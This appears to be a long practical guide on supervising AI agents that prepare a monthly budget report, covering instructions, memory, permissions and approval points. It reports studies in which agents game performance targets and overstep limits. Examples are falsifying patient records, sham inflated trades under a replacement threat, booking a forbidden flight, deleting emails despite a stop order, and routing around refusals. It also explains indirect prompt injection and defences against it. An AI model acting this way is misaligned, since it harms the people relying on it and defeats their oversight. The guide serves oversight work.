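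| Prescribed steps | Names each source, rule and operation in order | Writing takes longest, the analyst must already know a good method, and a renamed tab can break it |

In Anthropic's data, Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions. Controlling the steps therefore seems to require returning to the agent more often, which reduces the time saved. However, the sessions weren't an experiment, and users may keep closer control of delicate work.

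A goal is enough when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, as with a first draft of the report's covering note. Prescribed steps make sense when the method itself matters, as when the finance department requires a particular way of matching invoices. For the first budget report, agreeing on a plan is probably best. Reading a ten-line plan takes a few minutes and may show that the agent intends to use last year's tab, though approving the plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Once a plan has worked for a month or two, the analyst can turn its stable parts into prescribed steps and leave the open-ended part, looking into odd figures, as a goal.

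### Broad goals and dishonesty

The choice also affects how honestly people behave when they delegate. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, most of which used a standard test of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls, reported each one and earned one cent per point reported, so reporting all sixes paid the most.

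In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll. Others chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program. A third group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In the second study, 801 people did the same, but delegation was optional and about half of those offered it accepted. Results were similar in both:

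| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By writing explicit rules | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | About 15% |

The researchers' explanation is that a person who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to state the lie, while a person who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. Using a dial may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, but the result held when they changed the labels at the ends of the dial.

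Köbis and colleagues next tested delegation in ordinary sentences, which is how office workers delegate. They asked 390 people to write instructions for both a human and a machine agent. People requested some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, roughly the same share as with explicit rules, and didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. In a further study, participants reported earnings subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machine agents to declare slightly less of their income than human agents, 82.9 percent against 85.0 percent.

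The larger difference was in how the agents responded to instructions to cheat. Human agents fully carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of them, even though complying paid more. The AI models did so for about 95 percent in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. Warnings reduced the AI models' compliance, but general reminders about fairness did much less than a specific ban at the end of the user's instructions: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances".

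The stakes were a few cents, and the models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well out of date. Newer models may refuse more often. The finding about people depends less on the model, and it gives an analyst reason to be wary of instructions such as "make sure October comes in under budget", which don't ask for a false figure but leave room for one.

### Giving an agent a target

An agent can also cheat when nobody intended it to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated workplace tasks in which a performance target conflicted with a rule. Depending on the model, agents broke rules in 0 to 62.8 percent of runs. In one case, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. It relabelled 25 other patients as data-entry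 errors and overwrote their laboratory results.

Softer wording didn't reliably reduce misbehavior. GPT-5.5 misbehaved in 17.5 percent of runs when it was told it had to meet the target and in 25 percent when it was told only what was at stake. Grok 4.20 misbehaved less with the softer wording, in 56.4 percent of runs compared with 69.2 percent.

Agents often break rules when they find that they can't reach the target within them. In an example from *Agentic Pressure* (2026), an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using a plane. It searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight "as an exception". An assignment with a target should therefore include what to do if the agent can't meet it, such as stopping and reporting the shortfall.

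The assignment should also rule out obvious shortcuts. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, researchers gave agents running two rival roasters a $20,000 revenue target and threatened to replace them if they missed it. When the recent model GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, the firms sold each other equal quantities of coffee at about 60 times the market price in all three runs so each could record the revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused such trades under the same target. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, eliminated the inflated trades. This agrees with Köbis and colleagues' result for specific bans. However, a sentence can only exclude tricks that its writer has thought of or described broadly enough to cover.

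Limits on a total need particular care. In a simulation from *EAIR* (2026), a group of agents shared a cap of $40 a quarter, and each agent could approve payments of up to $20. The group exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those no payment exceeded $20. Telling each agent to add up earlier payments before making another would at least direct it to the total already spent.

The analyst's test of completion, that total spending matches the ledger, also gives the agent a target. The agent can meet it by finding the missing invoice or by changing a row. The longer assignment therefore includes instructions not to alter figures to make the totals agree, and to stop if they still differ.

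## Managing what the agent can see and remember

In November the analyst can paste October's assignment into a new request, or rely on the agent's saved notes for the parts that haven't changed. Relying on the notes saves time, but the agent may act on some that the analyst has never read. Supervising a context-aware agent therefore includes controlling what it can look up and what it keeps.

### What reaches the model

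A model works from the text in its context window, which has a fixed size measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). For the budget report, the window must hold everything the harness passes to the model, including each email and spreadsheet row the agent has opened. In February, Anthropic added a one-million-token window, in beta, to its Sonnet 4.6 model (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). A mailbox of 10,000 messages averaging 300 tokens each would need three million tokens.

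The harness therefore searches connected applications and loads only what looks relevant, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Claude uses it to search a user's old conversations. These searches appear as steps in the current chat, with links to the original conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A user can check a result by following its link, but can't use the links to find what the search missed. If the head of facilities sent a new budget under the subject line "revised numbers", a search for "October budget" might not find it, and the agent would keep using the old figure.

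A long job can fill even a large context window. Since November 2025, Claude has summarised the earlier part of a chat when the chat nears the limit. This lets the work continue, but the summary may leave out a detail that matters later, such as an instruction not to email anyone. Lasting rules are safer in a file that the agent can reopen.

Persistent memory is text that the harness stores outside the window and loads in later sessions. The Decoder describes a simple version in Claude Code, which writes a file of notes for each project and loads it the next time someone works on that project. Storing a note doesn't change the model, so the note only affects sessions where the harness loads it.

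Until July, the Claude app wrote a daily summary of each user's chats. It now saves separate topics during the conversation, either on its own or when the user asks it to remember something.

### A digital employee's day

Microsoft Research's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* (2026) describes an experimental system of "digital employees". These are agents with a lasting identity, a role and a work schedule, and they operate Microsoft Office through its ordinary screens. A simulated day has three stages:

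1. The agent loads memory from previous sessions and writes a plan for the day.
2. It works through overlapping tasks in repeated cycles. In each cycle it retrieves what it needs, chooses and carries out an action, and stores the result.
3. At the end of the day it writes a reflection and adds what it has learned to long-term memory.

The system keeps current work separate from long-term records, and shortens routine observations but preserves critical ones. It gives complex operations such as web research to subagents with their own context, so material from different tasks doesn't mix.

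Microsoft Research first tested three existing agent systems without these additions. As the number of simultaneous tasks rose from 12 to 46, the share the agents completed fell from 16.7 to 8.7 percent. They couldn't hold the details of so many tasks at once, and information from one task interfered with reasoning about others.

Agents using the full CORPGEN system completed 15.2 percent of the 46 tasks. The largest gain, from 8.7 to 15.2 percent, came from letting agents store records of completed tasks and reuse them in similar work. The claim that CORPGEN completes up to 3.5 times as many tasks uses a different baseline, 4.3 percent, for the same load, and Microsoft Research doesn't explain why the baselines differ. Measured against 8.7 percent, CORPGEN completed about 1.7 times as many.

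Grades based on the finished files agreed with human judgement about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for grades based on screenshots and action logs.

Models have improved greatly since February, so the completion rates are out of date. The benefit of stored experience is more likely to last, but the evidence for it comes from a single six-hour session. Microsoft Research said memory across several workdays still needed testing, and an agent preparing a monthly report needs memory that lasts for weeks.

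### Claude Duet

Anthropic's Claude Duet, which opened to a waitlist of US subscribers on October 21, already offers that kind of continuity. It sends a short brief each morning on the most important items in the user's connected applications, then messages the user during the day only when something needs attention. It starts with the memory, skills and applications from the user's existing Claude account and keeps everything in one thread, according to Anthropic's *Claude Duet*. It also adds to that memory, so something it picks up from a mailbox may later influence an ordinary chat.

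In Anthropic's demonstration of Duet, a café owner is 26 days from opening a new location. Duet has built a 41-item checklist from the owner's last two openings, and reports that 33 items are done or on track and one needs the owner's attention that day. If Duet hadn't retained this context, the owner would have to find the old checklists and explain them again. The demonstration shows what Anthropic intends Duet to do, but not how reliably Duet does it.

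Duet checks applications every few hours, because constant checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster, according to *Claude推出主动型Agent Duet，满脑子还是上班*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. If the facilities department revised its budget at ten in the morning, Duet might not detect the change until the afternoon.

### How much memory is worth

The invented figures from the break-even test illustrate what memory is worth to the analyst. Suppose memory cuts briefing time from 20 minutes a month to 5, but bad notes sometimes cause new errors.

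| Loss from a missed error | Cost of each extra percentage point of faulty reports | Increase that cancels the 15-minute saving |
|---|---|---|
| 600 minutes | About 2 minutes | About 8 percentage points |
| 6,000 minutes | About 15 minutes | About 1 percentage point |

Memory can cause quite a few errors and still save time if the errors are minor, but if they are serious, one extra faulty report in a hundred is enough to cancel the benefit. The table's figures also depend on the review still catching three-quarters of errors, which may be optimistic because the analyst can't tell from the report alone which notes the agent used.

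### Outdated facts

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models notice that a stored fact no longer holds. They wrote 400 scenarios about everyday topics, had experts validate them, and asked three kinds of question about each. The right-hand column below applies the questions to the budget report, after facilities has switched from reporting in thousands to reporting full amounts.

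| What the question tests | What a good agent would do |
|---|---|
| Whether the model detects that the old fact is outdated | Answer that facilities now reports full amounts |
| Whether it rejects a request that assumes the old fact | Point out the change when the analyst asks it to "convert facilities from thousands as usual" |
| Whether it applies the new fact without a reminder | Enter a budget of 410,000 as 410,000, not 410 million |

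Models often accepted outdated assumptions in the questions. This is a problem for supervisors, because people who forget about a change will phrase their requests as if it had never happened. An analyst checking a stored fact should ask, for example, which unit the facilities department uses, without suggesting the answer.

The models also had trouble recognising that one change can invalidate other memories. *PACMI* (2026) describes a test for this with 100 cases, each containing a chain of three memories. The agent's notes might include a facilities budget of 410,000, a remaining balance of 90,000 calculated from it, and a conclusion that facilities can afford an 80,000 repair. If the budget falls to 350,000, only 30,000 remains and facilities can no longer afford the repair. An agent that corrects only the first note will still recommend it.

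Deleting every note about facilities would solve this problem but lose useful information. Each case in *PACMI* therefore includes a related memory that is still valid, and one of the case's three questions is about the past. For example, the old budget was correct in October, so October's report should still show it. Memory needs to record when a fact started and stopped being true, as well as its latest value.

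Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that revises related memories when it stores a new fact, and they consider this approach promising. The analyst can do something similar by hand. After correcting a fact, they can ask the agent to list every other note that depends on it.

A budget that is 3 percent out of date looks normal, so it is harder to spot than an outdated unit, which makes the figure wrong by a factor of a thousand.

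### The March correction

Suppose the IT department agrees in March to pay one 9,000 security invoice that would normally count as facilities spending. The analyst tells the agent to "put the security invoice under IT", and the agent saves a note that security invoices belong under IT. In April, it puts that month's invoice under IT too. Facilities now appears to have 9,000 more to spend than it does, and IT appears to have 9,000 less.

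The April report still passes the analyst's main check, that the total matches the ledger, because moving an invoice between departments doesn't change total spending. The invoice is genuine, and the agent has put its source beside the figure. The analyst may discover the error only when the head of IT complains. The analyst could catch it earlier by asking the agent to list every adjustment it made and the instruction or note behind each one.

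The note was wrong because the analyst never said the correction applied only to March, and the agent turned an instruction about one invoice into a rule about all of them. Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it* gives a milder example, in which someone who once asked for help with catering might get sandwich suggestions in every new chat. The article recommends deleting the conversation afterwards.

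That advice no longer works. According to Anthropic's current help page, deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories that came from it. Deleting a memory still leaves the conversation, which Claude may find when it searches past chats. To remove the March correction completely, the analyst has to delete both.

### One client's material in another client's work

An agent with memory can also reuse a correct fact in the wrong place. If an accountant uses one agent for two competing firms, it might put one firm's supplier prices in the other's forecast. The accountant would catch the mistake if an unfamiliar name appeared in the forecast, but probably not if the prices appeared only as an unexplained assumption.

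Claude lets users divide their work into projects, each with its own memory. In a project, Claude uses that project's memory and memory from chats outside projects, but not memory from other projects. The older version of memory also kept project notes out of ordinary chats. Now Claude can use those notes in ordinary chats by default if the user's memory is on. If it then saved a detail about one client to the user's general memory, that detail could reach another client's project. Turning off "Use account memory" on a project's page keeps its memory fully separate.

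### Wrong inferences about the user

An agent may also draw the wrong conclusion about the person it works for. If the analyst twice asks for a one-page report because the finance director is travelling, the agent might record that the analyst prefers short reports and start leaving out the notes on disputed figures. The numbers are still correct, so the analyst may notice only that the reports have become less useful.

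Anthropic tested whether memory made Claude too accommodating or reinforced harmful patterns in conversation, and adjusted the feature after finding responses that needed work. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics, but it does store communication preferences and working style. It could therefore still wrongly remember that a user prefers short reports.

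### Contextual integrity

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information carries the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, so passing it on can be inappropriate even when it is accurate. Whether it is appropriate depends on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which people shared it. A patient expects a doctor to discuss a test result with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

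In the running example, the head of facilities might email the analyst that next year's budget is lower because two people are losing their jobs. The analyst needs the figure and may need the reason. If the agent includes the reason in a report for every department head, the two employees could learn from the report that they are losing their jobs. Neither an access check nor a fact check would prevent this, because the agent has permission to read the email and repeats it accurately.

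Duet includes a classifier, a separate model that checks each message for leaks of sensitive information. Anthropic designed it to reject requests to share the most strictly protected information, such as credit card numbers and government identification. Sharing information about health or personal finances requires the user's explicit authorisation, according to DoNews. Sorting information by type should prevent some serious leaks, but a rule based only on type could easily miss the job cuts, which are sensitive because of who would read about them.

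Limits based on the setting come closer to Nissenbaum's idea. According to Anthropic, what Claude can access in the messaging service Slack depends on the channel, and everyone in the channel can see the result. If the channel's members are the people entitled to the material, the agent has fewer opportunities to show it to anyone else.

Researchers have begun testing models for this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, cites CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark for contextual integrity in models with such memory. A firm can run a crude test by putting a harmless invented fact in one project and asking the agent for it in another. If the agent produces the fact, the projects aren't separate. A single failure to produce it is much weaker evidence that they are separate, because the agent may not have searched for it.

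### Setting up memory for a recurring job

The budget report should have its own project, with account memory turned off, and a folder containing only the files the job needs. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* advises keeping sensitive files out of any folder Claude can access, and consulting the owner of the data. Privacy International's *Claude* recommends reviewing connected applications regularly and disconnecting those no longer in use. With this separation, the agent can't use what it learned elsewhere, but most of what it needs for this report is specific to the report.

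The analyst also needs to know when memory is on. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026), when Anthropic extended Claude's memory to Cowork in August, users couldn't keep it on in chat and off in Cowork. They can now turn memory off for a single task before sending the first message. Cowork sessions that run on the user's own computer don't use memory, so an agent that had facilities' units in memory during a cloud session may not have them in a session on a laptop.

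Claude lists its memories by topic, and users can read, edit or delete each one. The list is most worth reading after an unusual month, when exceptions are most likely to have become rules. For anything that affects a figure, a short file in the project folder is better than relying on the agent's own notes, because the analyst can decide exactly what it contains:

| Note | Where it came from | When it applies |
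|---|---|---|
| Facilities reports its budget in thousands | Head of facilities, October | Until facilities changes its format; check every January |
| If a department sends two budgets, list both and leave the cell blank | Analyst, October | Every report |
| Count the 9,000 security invoice under IT | Head of IT, March | March report only |

Automatic deletion can't replace the last column. If an organisation sets a retention period for chats, Claude may also delete memories that nobody has updated within that period, although project memory is exempt. But a fact's age is a poor guide to whether it is still true. A one-year limit would leave the March correction in place for April, and could eventually delete the note about facilities' units while it was still correct.

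A firm also has to decide who owns what the agent has learned. On Anthropic's plans for organisations, the account's owners can turn memory off for everyone, but they can't view or edit an employee's individual memories. Turning memory off doesn't delete existing memories, and employees can't view or delete theirs until it is turned back on. Exports of conversation history include memories, so employees shouldn't assume their memories are private. Anthropic doesn't log employees' edits to memories, so it's hard to find out later who changed a rule.

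If the analyst leaves, a successor will need the rules for the report but is not entitled to notes about the analyst's working style. The rules therefore belong in a shared file with a named owner in the finance department. Deleting a Claude project also deletes its memory, so someone should first copy any rules the firm still needs.

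## Setting permissions and approval points

The rules in the project folder tell the agent what to do, but they don't stop it from doing anything else. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

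A permission, unlike an instruction, is a limit that the harness or the application enforces. An agent with a read-only login to the accounting system can't use that login to change a record, however it interprets the assignment. An approval point lets the agent take an action only after a person consents.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers had to decide how much to leave to a machine long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. Their ten levels of automation, in the form that later researchers usually quote, begin with a computer that offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers all the options, then a few, then a single suggestion. The remaining levels are about consent and notice:

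- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- Level 6: it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
- Level 7: it acts, then tells the person.
- Level 8: it tells the person only if asked.
- Level 9: it tells the person only if it decides to.
- Level 10: it decides everything and ignores the person.

Current permission settings still use these distinctions. An approval prompt is level 5 and a notification is level 7. For reversible actions, Yan suggests something like level 6, with a short countdown in which the user can cancel.

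In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The division was needed because a single number can't describe a system that does some parts of a job alone and leaves others to a person. For the budget report, the agent might collect and compare the figures without help, suggest which of two facilities budgets to use, and be unable to send anything.

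*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. In the paper, autonomy means how far an agent's developers designed it to work without user involvement, which is separate from how capable it is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

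| Level | The user's role | The budget report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The analyst opens each source and asks the agent to match particular rows |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its part | The agent matches invoices while the analyst looks into odd figures |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks the analyst how to treat disputed budgets |
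| 4 | Approver: consents to consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | The agent asks only before it sends the report |
| 5 | Observer: can watch the agent or switch it off, but not direct it | The agent builds and sends the report |

These levels are numbered in the opposite direction to Shao and colleagues' Human Agency Scale, where H1 is full automation. Some organisations may come across the five levels in risk assessments, since *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them all and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones.

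### Why one agent needs several levels

Feng and colleagues' levels describe an agent as a whole, but its actions can have very different consequences. A bad search of the Reports folder wastes some time, but if the agent sends the wrong report, department heads may act on the figures before the analyst can correct them. A single level for both actions would either make searching tediously slow or be too loose for sending. The approver level partly allows for this, because the agent handles most actions alone and waits for approval only before consequential ones.

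People who use agents at work also treat read-only access differently from other permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1 percent were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 56.1 percent said they would never give an agent full administrative control of a machine.

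### A procedure for setting permissions

The analyst can set permissions in three steps.

1. **List the actions.** Describe each one by what it changes and who will see the result. "Use email" is too broad, because it covers searching, drafting, deleting and sending.
2. **Sort them by reversibility, stakes and privacy.** Can someone undo the action, and would anyone notice in time to do so? How much harm would a mistake cause? What private information would the action expose, and to whom?
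3. **Assign each action to one of four settings.** Actions that are reversible, low in stakes and reveal nothing sensitive can be automatic. If the analyst would want to know about a reversible action afterwards, the agent should notify them. It should wait for approval before an action that is hard to undo or that other people will see. The analyst should forbid anything the task doesn't require, and anything too serious to delegate.

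If an action fits two settings, the stricter one should apply. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) similarly recommends that software enforcing permissions check the prohibitions first, then the automatic approvals, and send only the remaining actions to a person.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Stakes | Privacy | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the budget emails | It changes nothing | Low | May reveal staff matters | Automatic, for budget messages only |
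| Edit a copy of the spreadsheet | Yes, by deleting the copy | Low | Exposes nothing new | Notify |
| Send the report to department heads | No | Medium to high | Many people will see it | Approve |
| Change an accounting record | Partly, but other reports may already have used it | High | Exposes little | Forbid |

Reading mail is the hardest action to classify. It changes nothing, yet 58.9 percent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Yan classifies the operation separately from the sensitivity of the data, because a harmless operation, such as reading a bank record, can still involve sensitive data. The analyst can reduce the exposure by moving the budget messages to their own folder and giving the agent access only to that folder.

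October's assignment did not allow the agent to send email. After a few good reports, the analyst could let the agent prepare the email and wait for approval before sending it. The agent should still not be allowed to change the accounting record, because the report doesn't require it. If the agent finds an invoice under the wrong department, it can list the error for the finance staff to correct.

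Whether an action can be undone also depends on the workplace. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees kept backups so that mistakenly deleted files could be recovered. Editing the shared spreadsheet is less risky if it has a version history. But a backup doesn't help if a department head has already spent money based on a wrong figure.

Even well-chosen permissions leave some room for overreach. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. The agent had permission to change them, but the user hadn't intended it to. An agent with access to only one folder, containing a copy of the spreadsheet, would have less room to make unintended changes.

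A refusal can be ambiguous too. After one person refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued the work another way, and the person couldn't tell whether the new approach respected their limits. If the analyst refuses to let the agent move an invoice in the accounting system, the agent may reasonably think it can make the same adjustment in the report. The analyst should say whether the refusal covers only that action or every way of achieving the same result.

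### Delegation regret

People can object to an agent's action, even one done well, because it went beyond what they would have authorised. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this "delegation regret" in *Assistant or Actor?* and distinguish it from dissatisfaction with an agent's errors.

They asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students had all used ChatGPT but had little experience of delegating to agents. They worked with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent on several five-point scales, including these three:

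| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

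OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 commented on this, and 18 wanted a preview. In the scheduling task, eight students mentioned that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people demand approval. Students were content to let the agent proceed with the assignment check, which had the highest stakes. However, the agent only identified a file and didn't submit it, so the students could still check its answer. Sending the email was both irreversible and visible to someone else, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two properties.

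The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the distrust may have been about quality. Whether the agent exceeded its authority is also debatable, because the task was to write *and send* the email. One student admitted having told the agent to send it, but still thought the agent should have paused for a review. The students seem to have thought they were only giving permission to prepare the email, and that they would still decide whether to send it. The sample was narrow, with only 20 computer science students, and all of them did the tasks in the same order with the same agent.

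The result is still a good reason for the analyst to require approval immediately before the agent sends the report, even if the assignment includes sending it. The agent should show the recipients, the message and the attachment together. A notification is enough for files it creates along the way.

### Asking too often and too rarely

Close supervision is common, at least among technology workers. In a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 respondents, 63 percent said they rarely or never let agents finish tasks without human intervention (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). But frequent requests for approval can make people less careful.

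Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the tendency to stop paying attention to what one is approving. The company found that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of prompts, but this is weak evidence of fatigue because most of the requests were probably safe. Its tests with dangerous commands are more informative. According to the software vendor Hyrax, people blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

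Users who get too many approval prompts may let the agent act without asking. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the agent was acting without asking, in some cases because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Such reports show that damage can occur when agents ask too rarely, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

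The agent could easily ask for too many approvals on the budget report. If it asked before filling in each of the 200 rows, and each answer took 15 seconds, the analyst would spend 50 minutes on approvals, longer than the 40-minute review in the break-even example. By row 150, the analyst would probably not be reading the prompts.

Yan's experiment shows how setting rules in advance can fail. Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information,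 deleting things and accessing private information.

Participants who set rules blocked about 40 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 percent for those who decided every action and 54 percent for those with automated review. Only the difference between setting rules and deciding every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules were weak mainly because 81 percent of them were set to "ask", which left the decision to the participant. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules.

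No real money or data was at risk, and some participants may have liked the extras. Even so, "ask" was a poor choice for at least one category, private information. The day's task required none, so "never" would have blocked every excessive action of that kind without hindering the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. A fixed rule is better than an approval point when the analyst already knows the answer.

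Software can also reduce the number of prompts in several ways:

- **A sandbox** is a closed workspace where the agent can act freely because it can't affect anything outside. Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). It works only if someone has set the boundary correctly.
- **Plan approval** replaces many small decisions with one larger one.
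- **Narrow permissions** let a person approve a repeated action within limits, such as sending email only to addresses at one company.
- **Automated review** uses a model to judge each action. In August, Anthropic made this the default for most Claude Code subscribers, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. But users may have little or no control over the reviewing model, as *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out.

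The effectiveness of automated review also depends on how people respond to the actions it flags. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven excessive actions to participants, who approved them 46 percent of the time.

For the budget report, the project folder can serve as a simple sandbox. The analyst approves the plan at the start and the email at the end, and the agent works without interruption in between. With only two prompts a month, the analyst can read each one carefully. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may click "allow" out of habit or haste. So twelve approved emails alone aren't a reason to let the agent send future ones without approval.

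### What an approval prompt should show

A person can read a prompt carefully and still make the wrong decision if it leaves out the relevant facts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Half of the requests would have broken the user's restrictions. Each participant used one of four kinds of prompt:

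| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

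More information reduced unsafe approvals, but it also added time and led to a few more refusals of legitimate requests. It is less certain that reorganising the same facts helped, because the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance.

Short prompts fail because the problem may lie in an earlier step. "Send the October report to the department heads?" looks harmless, even if the report repeats the facilities email about job cuts. A better prompt would be:

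> You asked for only budgets and spending, but the attached report also includes a staffing note from the head of facilities. Should I send the report to all department heads?

The software should take the facts in an approval prompt from its own record of the agent's actions, because the agent's summary may leave out whatever the agent overlooked.

### Instructions in what the agent reads

An agent that reads email and documents also reads text written by people outside the organisation. Some of that text may contain instructions, and a model can wrongly treat them as part of its assignment because both arrive in the same context window. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The agent should be able to copy figures from a supplier's invoice, but it should not let the invoice determine where it sends them.

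The analyst can tell the agent to treat documents only as information, but the model may fail to follow that instruction. It is safer to grant access to private data separately from the ability to send data out. If an agent can read the ledger but can't send anything, a misleading document may still spoil the report but can't cause the agent to pass the ledger to an outsider. The agent also has little to leak if it can send messages but can't read private files.

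"Sending" should include every way that information can leave, such as sharing a file or posting in a channel that outsiders can read. A list of approved recipients helps, but it isn't enough alone, because an approved recipient can still receive data that the user said to withhold, as in a scenario from Hossain and colleagues.

The analyst can therefore let the agent build the report without permission to send it, then check the file and send it themselves. They could also give the agent a separate tool that can attach only the approved file and send it only to the department heads. If the mail connection offers only full access, the analyst can save the budget emails in the project folder and leave the mailbox disconnected. Saving the emails takes a few minutes a month, but unlike an approval prompt, this setup still protects the data when the analyst is tired or in a hurry.

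## Watching the agent and stepping in

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do the job wrong. For example, an agent with read-only access to the accounting system could spend an hour matching October's invoices to last year's budgets. An analyst who checks on it after ten minutes can stop it, but people are bad at monitoring a system that rarely fails.

### From five stages of supervision to seven

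Sheridan, who helped devise the ten levels of automation, also described the job of a person in charge of an automated system such as an autopilot or an industrial robot. This framework of supervisory control has five stages:

1. **Plan:** learn what the system can do, then choose the goal, the limits and the overall approach.
2. **Teach:** translate the plan into instructions the system can follow.
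3. **Monitor:** observe whether the work is going as intended.
4. **Intervene:** revise the instructions or take more direct control.
5. **Learn:** use what happened to plan better next time.

Revised instructions send the supervisor back to teaching. When the work finishes satisfactorily, the lessons go into the next plan.

AI agents choose more of their own methods than the machines Sheridan studied. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, therefore revised the framework. They watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they had worked. The result has seven stages:

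| Stage | Change from Sheridan's framework | The budget report |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Now includes the first round of teaching, because the agent can act on the plan directly | The analyst writes the assignment and corrects the agent's plan |
| Monitor | Little change | The analyst checks which files the agent has opened |
| Wait | New | The analyst answers mail while the agent matches invoices |
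| Review | Separate from monitoring | The analyst checks the finished report |
| Teach | Now covers only corrections | The analyst explains how to treat credit notes |
| Manual fix | The supervisor's direct control becomes a stage of its own | The analyst corrects a misspelt department name |
| Update assets | Lessons go into files the agent can use, as well as the supervisor's memory | The analyst adds the credit-note rule to the project folder |

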